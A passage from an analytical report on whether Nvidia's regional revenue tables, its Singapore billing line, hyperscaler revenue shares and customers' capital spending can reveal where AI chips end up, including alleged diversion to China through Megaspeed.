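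Restating this one quarter under the new rule lowered the share of revenue from outside the United States from 50 percent to 30 percent. The rule therefore explains the whole drop between the July 2025 filing (50 percent) and the October filing (31 percent). EconoTimes compares the two filings' figures, which makes revenue appear to shift suddenly toward American customers.

Comparing whole years can mislead in the same way. The next table shows Nvidia's regional revenue in billions of dollars. The first column comes from Voronoi's *Nvidia Sales Revenue by Geographic Distribution (2010–2024)*, which summarizes the figures as Nvidia originally published them, and the other three come from Nvidia's later filings.

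| Region | Fiscal 2025, billing | Fiscal 2025, headquarters | Fiscal 2026, headquarters | Quarter to July 2026, headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | 149.6 | 60.1 |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 27.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | no line | no line | no line |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 | 215.9 | 96.2 |

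An analyst who compared China's $17.1 billion in the old annual report with its $19.7 billion in the new one would conclude that sales to China grew by 15 percent. On a consistent basis, they fell by 21 percent, from $25.0 billion to $19.7 billion. An inspector who relied on the first comparison to estimate how many chips a country added in a year would get even the direction of the change in sales wrong.

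The latest regional table Nvidia has filed covers the July 2026 quarter, the second of fiscal 2027. For the following quarter, Nvidia announced total revenue of $115.8 billion but missed the deadline for the full report. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls over financial reporting, and that investors can no longer rely on its past assurances about those controls. The weaknesses the company describes concern senior managers, who failed to report relationships and to set the right tone. This isn't evidence that the regional figures are wrong, but it weakens one reason for using company accounts as evidence, which is that somebody independent has checked the system that produces them.

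### Why Taiwan's share is so large

Taiwan accounted for 28 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the July 2026 quarter, far more than the island's data centers could plausibly absorb. The share is this high because Taiwanese firms build a large part of the world's AI servers, and when one of them buys chips, it is Nvidia's direct customer.

Suppose that, in the first invented sale, the US cloud company had bought finished servers from the Taiwanese firm instead of ordering the chips itself. The vendor would then have invoiced the Taiwanese firm, whose head office is also in Taiwan. Both published bases would place the $300 million in Taiwan, although the chips would still end up in Texas. The same 10,000 chips could therefore appear under Singapore, the United States or Taiwan, depending on the basis used and who placed the order.

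Orders can also shift quickly from one type of customer to another. Revenue from Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion in the previous quarter to $27.0 billion in the July 2026 quarter, while revenue from the United States fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. The earlier figures come from subtracting the July quarter from the half-year totals in the same filing. The shift probably happened because server makers placed a larger share of the orders and American companies a smaller one, not because data-center construction moved from the United States to Taiwan in three months. The regional table can't confirm this, because it has no information about the final buyers.

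Nvidia gives one figure for the location of end customers rather than server makers. In a footnote to the fiscal 2026 table, it estimates that 76 percent of data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. The other 24 percent was for end customers everywhere else, including Taiwan, Southeast Asia and China.

The Taiwan line also includes non-data-center products, so the exact value of that 24 percent is unknown, but it can't be more than 24 percent of the whole line, or about $10.2 billion. At $37,200 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for the B200, that would pay for about 270,000 Blackwell chips, whose buyers could be in any of dozens of countries. This is an upper limit, but it covers only one year and one vendor.

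Even the 76 percent estimate doesn't show where the chips are installed, because an end customer based in the United States may put its servers in Norway or Malaysia. The estimate does identify where buyers are based more accurately than the main table does. That would help under an agreement that counted chips by owner, but one that counted them by location would need other data.

### Can the tables of different companies be added together?

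Other companies in the supply chain don't share one rule for assigning revenue to regions, which makes it harder to fill these gaps with their accounts. In their annual reports through fiscal 2025, AMD used the customer's billing location and TSMC mainly used the customer's headquarters. Broadcom mainly used the place of shipment or delivery, and Supermicro used the country it shipped to. Dell used the customer's location and separated only the United States from foreign countries. Any of them could change its rule, as Nvidia did, so an inspector would have to check the wording in every new filing.

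Combining AMD's table with Nvidia's is risky, even though they sell different chips, because the two companies assign revenue to regions by different rules. If the cloud company in the first invented sale bought from both through its Singapore office, AMD's revenue would appear under Singapore and Nvidia's under the United States. Before Nvidia changed its rule, both would have appeared under Singapore. The total would still have been wrong about where the chips were, but it would have classified both companies' sales the same way.

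Adding the revenue of companies at different stages of production causes a worse problem, because the same chip generates revenue at each stage. TSMC charges Nvidia for making the silicon. Nvidia sells the finished chip to Dell for, say, $30,000, and Dell sells it again inside a server. At the 38 percent markup in the H100 server breakdown, Dell would record about $41,400 per chip. Together, Nvidia and Dell would report $71,400 of revenue from one $30,000 chip, before counting TSMC's revenue. An analyst who divided that sum by the chip's price would count more than two chips instead of one. A common rule for assigning revenue to countries would not prevent this double counting.

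The vendor's and server maker's tables are more useful in sequence. In the second invented sale, an analyst using the vendor's accounts can trace the chips only to the US server maker. If the server maker reported revenue by ship-to location and delivered directly to the data center, its table would list the sale under Malaysia. The analyst would take the total number of chips from the vendor and use the server maker's table to assign the chips that went through that company to countries. This would work well if server makers published chip counts by country, but their regional revenue combines AI servers with ordinary servers, storage and other products. Dell also groups all foreign countries together, so its table couldn't separate Malaysia from Germany.

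### What the China line includes and leaves out

Nvidia's China revenue line matters most to anyone investigating diversion, but it is easy to misread. It now includes all revenue from direct customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong, whether they buy AI chips, gaming graphics cards, workstation products, networking equipment or anything else Nvidia sells. Those sales count even when the customer has Nvidia deliver the goods elsewhere.

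The restated figures suggest that Chinese companies received many of their invoices abroad. For the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia originally reported $5.5 billion from China by billing location. Subtracting the July quarter from the restated half-year gives $9.7 billion for that quarter by headquarters location, 75 percent more. Companies with head offices in China or Hong Kong must therefore have received at least $4.1 billion of invoices elsewhere. The figures don't show where those invoices went, what they covered or where Nvidia delivered the products.

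The choice of basis also affects estimates of how many chips were sold. Epoch AI's breakdown of fiscal 2025 starts from a Chinese share of about 13 percent of revenue, which matches the old billing figure. The restated share is 19 percent. Applying that share to the same $99.2 billion of hardware revenue, and assuming China bought only H20s, would raise the estimate of H20 sales from 1.06 million chips to about 1.56 million. The estimate for H100s and H200s would fall by about 220,000 because less revenue would remain for them.

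The lower H20 figure is probably more accurate. It fits the Reuters figure for 2024 shipments, and the wider headquarters line may include sales of other products and sales to Chinese server makers with foreign customers. But the two results differ by 500,000 H20s, or about 75,000 H100e, and an analyst can add that much to China's expected stock just by using the newer table.

The July 2026 quarter shows even more clearly why the China line should not be converted directly into chips. The line was $7.9 billion, although Nvidia's outlook for that quarter had assumed no revenue from data-center computing products in China. Nvidia later reported that shipments of Hopper data-center products to China were less than 1 percent of data-center revenue, or less than $0.9 billion. At least $7.0 billion of the line must therefore have come from something other than those shipments.

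Gaming and workstation products could account for some of the gap. But Nvidia's Edge Computing category, which includes them, brought in only $7.2 billion worldwide, so Chinese customers would have had to buy nearly all of it to explain the whole gap. Some of the rest may be networking equipment, or chips that server makers headquartered in China or Hong Kong bought and sent to other countries, since the 1 percent figure is based on destination and the China line is based on the customer's headquarters. Nvidia's regional table doesn't break revenue down by product, so it can't settle the question. An analyst who mistook the $7.0 billion for payments for Blackwell chips delivered to China, at $37,200 each, would add almost 190,000 chips to the country's expected holdings. If those chips didn't exist, China could declare everything it had and still appear to be hiding a very large stock.

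The line also leaves out chips that Chinese companies buy or use. If a Chinese company buys servers from a Taiwanese maker, Nvidia records the chips under Taiwan. The chips in the second invented sale appear under the United States, and would stay there even if the Singapore firm smuggled them into China.

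## Did the sales billed to Singapore hide chips sent to China?

Until mid-2025, Nvidia reported Singapore revenue separately, and in the last quarter it did so, Singapore accounted for more than a fifth of the company's revenue. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and several senators suspect that Nvidia stopped reporting Singapore separately to draw attention away from such sales. The published figures give this suspicion little support. Most of the Singapore revenue probably came from US companies that had their invoices sent there. Megaspeed's best-documented purchases came from a server maker in California, whose orders from Nvidia may not have been counted under Singapore.

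### What Nvidia reported under Singapore

The Singapore line followed Nvidia's old rule, which assigned revenue by the customer's billing location.

| Period | Billed to Singapore | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $6.8 billion | 11% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $23.7 billion | 18% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.0 billion | 20% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $10.2 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | no line | |

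The fiscal 2024 figure appears in a letter that Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren sent to Nvidia on 2 December 2026 (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The fiscal 2025 figure is from *Nvidia's CEO probe and Singapore ties* (Chee, 2026), and the quarterly figures are from Nvidia.

In its annual report for fiscal 2025, which the senators quote, Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoicing. It put shipments to Singapore at less than 2 percent of total revenue, or less than $2.6 billion. At least $21.1 billion of the sales billed to Singapore therefore shipped elsewhere, but Nvidia did not say where. Even the shipments to Singapore could matter to an inspector, because $2.6 billion would have bought about 92,000 H100s at $28,200 each, although the shipments probably included other products.

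Jensen Huang told the Senate that technology companies put their billing and procurement offices in Singapore because of its tax treaties, according to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026). Singapore's trade ministry gave a similar explanation in February 2025, saying that many customers used their Singapore offices to buy chips for products bound for the United States and other Western countries. But Chee notes that the ministry was citing Nvidia, so its statement doesn't independently confirm the company's account.

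### Why the Singapore subsidiary's accounts show far more

In November 2026, the Financial Times reported a much larger Singapore figure. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), Nvidia's subsidiary there had $117.8 billion of revenue in the year to January 2026, with $13.6 billion from another Nvidia company and $104.2 billion from outside customers. The $104.2 billion was 72 percent more than the year before and equal to almost half of the group's total revenue.

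These accounts count sales by the legal entity that made them, while the old Singapore line counted them by the customer's billing location. If the subsidiary sold chips to a Taiwanese server maker and sent the invoice to Taipei, the sale would be part of the $104.2 billion but would not have appeared in the Singapore line. The Financial Times describes the $23.7 billion for fiscal 2025 as revenue that the "Singapore office" generated, which could suggest that sales in Singapore more than quadrupled in a year.

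Growth of 72 percent implies that the subsidiary sold about $60.6 billion to outside customers in fiscal 2025. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore that year, so at least $36.9 billion of the subsidiary's sales must have gone to customers with billing addresses elsewhere.

The subsidiary must also have sold a lot to American customers. Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) reports that customers with head offices outside the United States accounted for $66.3 billion of the whole group's revenue in fiscal 2026. Even if all of them had bought through the Singapore subsidiary, the remaining $37.9 billion of its $104.2 billion in revenue would have had to come from US customers. This assumes that the subsidiary and the group record revenue in the same way.

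The subsidiary's profit was $53 million, less than five cents on every $100 of revenue. It is probably a sales office that buys products from other Nvidia companies and resells them at almost the same price. Its accounts are useful for studying Nvidia's taxes, but they can't show how many chips went to Singapore or passed through it.

### The senators' case and Nvidia's reply

Senators of both parties pressed Huang about Nvidia's missing Singapore revenue figure at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, IANS reports. He had returned as chief executive 11 days after resigning, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Dave McCormick, a Republican, said Singapore revenue had grown from $2 billion to $23 billion in two years, about twice as fast as the company. Angela Alsobrooks, a Democrat, found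 it strange that Nvidia reported 22 percent of its revenue from Singapore in one filing and stopped disclosing the figure in the next.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, linked the change to chip smuggling through Southeast Asia and asked for a full record of sales to the region, which Huang agreed to provide. Wyden and Warren make the most detailed case in their letter, which discusses the accounting change alongside the Megaspeed inquiry. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put the firm on its "no sell" list that June and then dropped the Singapore line. The senators ask whether Nvidia wanted to hide the extent of its ties to Megaspeed from investors.

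Huang replied that Nvidia had changed the table to help shareholders understand where its chips were going. He told Alsobrooks that a small city-state could not possibly account for 20 percent of Nvidia's business, and when another senator repeated the 22 percent figure, he answered, "It has never been 22 percent." Nvidia's July 2025 filing did give Singapore a 22 percent share by billing location, so Alsobrooks had cited the invoice figure correctly and Huang's denial was wrong about the filing. Huang was talking about where chips were shipped, and on that he was almost certainly right.

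At the same hearing, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia CEO acknowledges chip smuggling in public grilling at US Senate* (2026).

### Does the growth point to diversion?

McCormick's comparison is accurate. In fiscal 2025, the second of his two years, revenue billed to Singapore grew by about 250 percent, while Nvidia's total revenue grew by 114 percent. Slow growth in Nvidia's gaming business explains part of the difference, but data-center revenue still grew by only 142 percent. Revenue billed to Singapore again grew faster in the first half of fiscal 2026, by 98 percent compared with 64 percent for data-center revenue.

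Diversion could produce such growth, but so could large US customers moving more of their invoicing to Singapore. Nvidia's largest direct customer in fiscal 2025 accounted for 12 percent of its revenue, or $15.7 billion. If a customer of that size had moved all its invoicing to Singapore that year, the move would have explained most of the $16.9 billion increase in sales billed there. Nvidia has not disclosed whether any customer did this.

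Nvidia's restated accounts provide a partial test. In its report for the quarter ending in October 2025, Nvidia (2025) gave nine-month revenue totals by customer headquarters. Subtracting that quarter leaves the first half of the year, which Nvidia had already reported by billing location. US revenue for those six months was $44.2 billion by billing location and $58.6 billion by customer headquarters. Nvidia must therefore have billed US-headquartered customers for at least $14.4 billion outside the United States, equal to 75 percent of the $19.2 billion billed to Singapore.

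The same calculation for the first half of fiscal 2025 gives $7.7 billion. By this measure, US companies' foreign invoices grew 86 percent in a year, close to Singapore's 98 percent. This fits Nvidia's explanation well but doesn't prove it, because the figures are net of shifts in the other direction and some of the invoices may have gone to countries other than Singapore.

Megaspeed, by contrast, was probably too small to account for the growth in sales billed to Singapore. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Even if Nvidia had billed all of that to Singapore in fiscal 2025, it would have been only 8 percent of that year's Singapore total. Wyden and Warren cite a higher Wall Street Journal figure of nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June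 2025. Even that would be only 28 percent of the $42.9 billion billed to Singapore from the start of fiscal 2025 to July 2025.

### Does the timing point to concealment?

Nvidia published its first report without the Singapore line in November 2025. Scott told the hearing that Nvidia changed its reporting in June, the month when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. But the report for the July quarter, published in August, still had the line, and at 22 percent of revenue it was larger than ever.

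By the time Nvidia stopped reporting Singapore revenue, it had published figures for the whole period in which, according to the senators' letter, Megaspeed was acquiring chips. Ending the reporting could still have hidden a later fall in that revenue. If Megaspeed had bought $12 billion of chips over 16 months, and Nvidia had billed them all to Singapore, the cutoff would have removed about $2.3 billion a quarter from a $10.2 billion line. A fall of that size would have raised questions, unless growth in sales to other customers had offset it.

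*Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an audit expert who called the timing of the change "curious". Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, cautioned that public information cannot show whether concerns about Megaspeed caused it. His caution seems right, because the timing justifies asking for Nvidia's internal records but can't establish a motive.

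US regulators may be able to get those records. The senators' letter cites a New York Times report that the SEC is investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. According to EconoTimes, Huang was asked about this at the hearing and said he knew of discussions with the agency but not the details.

### Is the new table clearer about where chips go?

Huang's explanation conflicts with Nvidia's warning that shipping locations may differ from customers' headquarters. EconoTimes reports that John Reed Stark, a former SEC lawyer, considers the testimony inconsistent with filings that Huang signed or certified. Stark also acknowledged that Nvidia had consistently described Singapore in its filings since 2024 as a billing location rather than a destination.

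Nvidia could have shown where it shipped its chips by publishing revenue by ship-to location. It must have had at least some of the data, because it calculated that shipments to Singapore were less than 2 percent of revenue.

The new table is still the better guide to purchases by US companies that order through Singapore and install the chips in the United States. It is less informative than the old one about Singapore firms that bought directly from Nvidia, because their purchases now fall into "Other" with those of customers from Japan, Europe and the rest of the world.

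Nvidia's "Other" revenue category provides a check on the claim that Megaspeed acquired nearly $12 billion of chips from Nvidia. By customer headquarters, "Other" totaled $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025 and $2.0 billion in the following half-year, including all products and every country not listed separately. A Singapore-headquartered firm therefore can't have bought more than $6.4 billion directly from Nvidia in those 18 months. At least $5.6 billion of the $12 billion must have come through other companies, unless Nvidia assigned Megaspeed to another region or the $12 billion includes more than completed purchases.

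Megaspeed's records list $13.3 billion of contracts for Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025. That total could be inflated because it counts deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*.

### How much did Nvidia's 99 percent leave open?

Nvidia's best evidence is a footnote in its report for the July 2025 quarter. In it, Nvidia said that over 99 percent of "controlled Data Center compute revenue" billed to Singapore was for orders from US-based customers, both in that quarter and in the first half of the fiscal year. "Controlled" products were those that met the specifications for the main export-control categories for advanced chips and computers containing them.

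Nvidia did not publish how much of the Singapore line came from controlled products. Even if all of it did, less than 1 percent of the half-year's $19.2 billion is less than $192 million. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges for 2025, $192 million would buy about 5,200 B200s or 7,400 H100s and H200s. For the July quarter alone, the limit is $102 million, or about 2,700 B200s. If the footnote is accurate, non-US customers billed in Singapore could have bought only a few thousand restricted chips during those six months.

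The footnote covers a short period. For fiscal 2025, when Megaspeed was also buying, Nvidia described centralized invoicing in its note on Singapore but gave no percentage for US customers. Each percentage point of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore that year is $237 million, or the price of about 8,400 H100s. The restated accounts are also less reassuring for that year. They imply that at least $16.2 billion of purchases by US companies were invoiced abroad, equal to 68 percent of the sales billed to Singapore. Other customers, other products or both could account for the rest.

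The footnote also leaves out chips below the export limits, which probably include the H20. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress did not mention this exception and applied the 99 percent to all data-center compute revenue billed to Singapore in the quarter. The filing's narrower wording is safer to use.

The exception matters because the Singapore line may well have included chips sold to China legally. In the April 2025 quarter, Nvidia billed companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong at least $4.1 billion at locations outside both places. It billed only $1.6 billion that quarter to countries without their own line in its table, so at least $2.5 billion of the invoices must have gone to Singapore, Taiwan or the United States. Singapore seems the most likely because so many companies centralized their invoicing there.

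Some of those invoices were probably for H20s. Nvidia's H20 revenue fell by about $4 billion in the following quarter, after the United States began requiring a licence to export the chip to China, and the Chinese companies' invoices abroad fell to at least $1.2 billion. If all $2.5 billion had gone to H20s at $11,500 each, it would have bought about 217,000 chips, or 33,000 H100e. An inspector checking a cap on holdings would have to count chips that China bought before the licence requirement, although an investigator looking for export violations could ignore them.

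A bigger weakness is that "US-based customers" describes the company that placed the order. That company could build the chips into servers and sell them to a firm in Malaysia, and Nvidia could still count the order in its 99 percent.

### Would Megaspeed's servers have appeared under Singapore?

Megaspeed's known purchases followed this kind of route. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary got most of its chips from the US branch of a sanctioned Chinese company, according to trade records obtained by The New York Times. A letter from Senator Cotton's office identifies that company as Inspur, a server maker. AsiaOne reports that Megaspeed's records include purchases from Aivres, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur. One of those orders was for $804 million of equipment with Blackwell chips, according to Stanciuc.

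Nvidia sold its chips to Aivres in California, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. If it also sent the invoices there, the old table would have counted these sales under the United States. The servers didn't need to pass through Singapore either. Thairath Online notes that reporters have traced Megaspeed's imports using customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia.

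The table below shows where Nvidia's revenue would have appeared if Megaspeed had obtained its chips in different ways.

| Nvidia's customer and billing location | Old table | New table | Would the 99 percent include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed, billed in Singapore | Singapore | Other | No |
| Megaspeed's subsidiary, billed in Malaysia | Other | Other | No, because not billed to Singapore |
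| Aivres, billed in California | United States | United States or China | No, because not billed to Singapore |
| Aivres, billed in Singapore | Singapore | United States or China | Yes, if Nvidia treats Aivres as US-based |
| Dell or Supermicro, billed in Singapore | Singapore | United States | Yes |

It is unclear where the new table counts sales to Aivres, because Nvidia has not said whether it goes by a subsidiary's own head office or its parent's. If it uses the parent's and regards Inspur as the parent, the new table would connect these sales to China more clearly than the old one did. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the company was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

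The table includes Dell and Supermicro because of another inquiry. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reported that Singapore was investigating whether the two companies' servers, shipped to Malaysia, contained Nvidia chips barred from China. If the chips did go from Malaysia to China, Nvidia's accounts would still have recorded only a sale to an American server maker.

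Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips, according to a New York Times investigation described by Asia Times. The investigation found that the servers' end customers were Chinese and included ByteDance and Alibaba. If Nvidia billed Aivres in California, the old table would have listed the sales of these chips under the United States.

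None of this shows that the servers ended up in China. AsiaOne reports that the Megaspeed records Reuters reviewed show neither hardware arriving there nor who used the computing power. If Chinese companies rented the servers in Malaysia, they used the chips remotely, and the chips were not physically missing.

### What could an inspector have learned from the line?

An inspector who used the revenue billed to Singapore to count the chips in the country would have greatly overcounted them. The $23.7 billion billed in fiscal 2025 equals about 840,000 chips at the 2024 price of an H100, and nearly all of them went elsewhere.

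The Singapore line was more useful when read with the footnote about US-based customers. If those customers' share had fallen from 99 to 90 percent in a later quarter, up to $1 billion of restricted chips on a line of $10.2 billion would have gone to other buyers, and an inspector could have asked Nvidia who they were. Nvidia dropped both the line and the footnote when it adopted the headquarters basis. It could have kept them alongside the new table, which would also have let outsiders continue to estimate how much US companies were buying through foreign offices.

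Even with both tables, an inspector could have noticed only unusual direct purchases, because a US server maker's order looks the same wherever the finished servers go.

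## Can data-center spending account for the chips that were sold?

Nvidia's regional tables don't show where a chip goes after a server maker buys it. An analyst can instead start from the capex of the companies that end up owning the chips, estimate how much of it went on AI chips, and see how many of the chips sold remain unaccounted for. In practice, capex mainly helps divide purchases among the largest buyers. Their combined purchases are estimated from Nvidia's own statements, and roughly a quarter of the computing power Nvidia has sold has no published owner.

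### What a capex figure contains

A hyperscaler's capex covers land, buildings, power and cooling equipment, networks, and servers for ordinary computing as well as AI. Amazon's also covers warehouses. The companies report the total regularly but don't break out how much goes to AI or to chips, as Epoch AI explains in its method for estimating who owns the world's AI chips.

A company's total capex sets a loose upper limit on what it could have spent on chips. In 2025, Microsoft's capex was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion. Oracle's was about $35 billion in the year to November. These four hyperscalers together spent about $307 billion, and the fifth, Amazon, spent more than any of them. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $193.7 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. The four could therefore have bought everything Nvidia's data-center division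 sold and had more than $110 billion left.

Capex totals alone can't show that anyone other than the hyperscalers bought chips. They also can't show that a hyperscaler bought at least a given number of chips, which an inspector would need to know to call its declaration too low. Both conclusions require outside evidence of who bought how much.

### How much do the largest customers buy?

Nvidia provides some of that evidence in statements about its quarterly results, because investors want to know how much it depends on a few customers. Epoch AI collected these statements, interpreting "large cloud service providers" as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" as those four plus Meta. In May 2026, Nvidia published figures going back to early 2024 that split quarterly data-center revenue between a new "Hyperscale" category and all other customers. The table compares the statements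 with these figures.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's statement at the time | Customers it covered | Hyperscale share, May 2026 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | roughly 45% | Cloud service providers | 40% |
| January 2025 | about 50% | Large cloud service providers | 54% |
| April 2025 | just under 50% | Large cloud service providers | 45% |
| July 2025 | about 50% | Large cloud service providers | 58% |
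| January 2026 | slightly over 50% | Five largest, including Meta | 54% |

Over a full year, the estimated and reported hyperscaler shares of Nvidia's data-center revenue match well. In April 2026, before Nvidia published how much of this revenue came from hyperscalers, Epoch AI estimated that the five hyperscalers had accounted for over 55 percent of it in the past year. Nvidia's figures put their share at 54.5 percent, or $105.6 billion, for fiscal 2026.

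The match is much worse for single quarters. Hyperscale includes the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, according to Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), so its share should be larger than that of the cloud companies alone. In the quarters to July 2024 and April 2025, it was smaller than the cloud share Nvidia had originally reported. Nvidia may have counted other cloud companies in its earlier statements or revised its estimates. An analyst who added 13 percent for Meta to the "just under 50 percent" reported for cloud companies in the quarter to April 2025 would have put the hyperscalers' share at more than 60 percent, over 15 points too high.

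The new categories have not stayed fixed either. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026) reports Hyperscale revenue of $49 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 13 percent from the quarter before. That implies about $43.4 billion in the earlier quarter, but Nvidia's May figure for it was $37.9 billion. Nvidia probably moved some customers into Hyperscale in the meantime. If 80 percent of the $5.5 billion difference was for compute, that portion represents roughly 110,000 Blackwell chips at $39,400 each, the average price in Epoch AI's sales model. An analyst who estimated other customers' chips by subtracting Hyperscale revenue from the total would then count that many fewer, even though no chips had changed owner.

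Nvidia also has to estimate these shares, because many hyperscalers buy through server makers. According to Nvidia's annual report, as quoted by Epoch AI, the company estimates indirect customers' purchases from purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. The whole allocation is therefore based on Nvidia's judgement about where its customers' servers will go.

### How analysts divide the sales among companies

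Nvidia doesn't publish its revenue by named customer, so Epoch AI started from two outside estimates for 2024. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3 percent to Meta, 7.5 percent to Amazon and 5.6 percent to Alphabet. Omdia, a research firm, estimated the number of chips instead: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI converted Omdia's counts into revenue shares, averaged the two sources and rounded the results. It then divided by 0.88 to get shares of data-center revenue, because data centers brought in 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue and hyperscalers presumably buy few gaming cards. The resulting shares are 21 percent for Microsoft, 11 percent for Meta, and 8 percent each for Amazon and Google.

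The two sources agree fairly well, but both may be wrong about a particular company. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, 52 percent more than Omdia's estimate of its purchases. That would have been about 12.5 percent of all Hoppers sold. Meta never confirmed whether it bought them.

Shares of revenue also need a small correction before they become shares of chips. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by this factor:

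(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

If *h* is one half, a 5 percent discount gives 1.03 and a 10 percent discount gives 1.06. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

### Does the implied spending fit the capex?

Epoch AI uses capex to check whether its estimates of companies' spending on Nvidia chips are plausible. It multiplies Nvidia's data-center revenue by a company's estimated share of it, then divides the result by the company's capex. It applies this test to Microsoft and Meta because both rely mainly on Nvidia for AI computing. The ratio grew rapidly through 2023 and was about 30 percent at each company in 2024.

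The analysts' estimates were out of date for 2025, and the test exposed a problem with Meta's share. If that share had stayed at 11 percent, Meta would have spent about $21.3 billion with Nvidia, or 30 percent of its $72 billion capex, and Epoch AI's quarterly version of the calculation shows the ratio falling during 2025. That seemed wrong, because AI was presumably the reason Meta's capex was growing so fast. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13 percent, which gives $25.2 billion, or 35 percent of capex, and produces the gentle rise it expected. It left Microsoft's share at 21 percent, which implies spending of $40.7 billion, or 37 percent of Microsoft's capex.

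The argument for the increase is reasonable but not strong. Meta could have spent an unusually large part of its 2025 budget on land and buildings for chips that would arrive later, and the ratio should then have fallen. Epoch AI also built a model that estimates Nvidia purchases directly from capex. Its central estimates were 11 percent for Meta and 18 percent for Microsoft, which Epoch considers consistent with the figures it adopted. But for Meta, the direct model supports the old share as strongly as it could, and the two-point increase is worth $3.9 billion, or about 80,000 Blackwells.

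Epoch AI set its 2025 shares partly to put Microsoft's, Meta's and Oracle's Nvidia spending in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, in line with their capex. Using those shares as evidence that sales and capex agree would therefore be circular.

### From one company's capex to a number of chips

Meta's 2025 accounts show how wide the resulting range is. The calculation below uses the ratios implied by a Meta share of 11 to 14 percent, the upper end of Epoch AI's projection, and assumes that all the chips were Blackwells. The low case uses the average price in Epoch AI's sales model. The high case uses the lower price that would reconcile that model with Nvidia's announced Blackwell total.

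| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | $72.0 billion | $72.0 billion |
| Share spent on Nvidia data-center products | 30% | 38% |
| Spending on those products | $21.6 billion | $27.4 billion |
| Part that paid for compute, not networking | 80% | 85% |
| Spending on compute | $17.3 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Price per chip | $39,400 | $33,400 |
| Chips | 440,000 | 700,000 |
| Computing power, at 2.5 H100e per chip | 1.1 million H100e | 1.7 million H100e |

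The two results differ by about 640,000 H100e, even for a single year at a company with public accounts and an exact capex figure. Meta could omit several data centers of 100,000 H100e each from a declaration and still fall within the range.

The 30 to 38 percent in the second row came from estimates of Nvidia's revenue, not from Meta's accounts, so an analyst who had only the $72 billion would have to guess the percentage. The result also leaves out AMD's chips, which Meta buys in large numbers. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of all MI300Xs in 2024, a figure Epoch AI treats as a high-end estimate.

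### Why Google, Amazon and Oracle are harder to read

Google's capex is a poor guide to its Nvidia purchases because most of its AI computing comes from its own TPUs, about three quarters according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. In 2025 Google paid $12 billion to $13 billion for the TPUs themselves, and Epoch AI thinks total spending on TPU data centers was probably several times higher. Google's capex exceeded Meta's by only about $18 billion. If TPU data centers took more than that, Google had less left than Meta for everything else, which fits analysts' reports that it buys less from Nvidia, but this comparison doesn't show how much it buys.

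Amazon has the highest capex of the five, but a large minority of it goes to retail infrastructure such as warehouses, and Amazon also builds data centers around its Trainium chips. For both companies, Epoch AI relies more on press reports of orders. *The Information* reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. The companies canceled or delayed some of those orders after the racks overheated.

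From this evidence, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon and Google each accounted for about 9 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue. It considers a share as low as 5 percent ($9.7 billion) or as high as 15 percent ($29.1 billion) unlikely for either company. Within that range, either company's Nvidia spending could still be several billion dollars above or below the central estimate.

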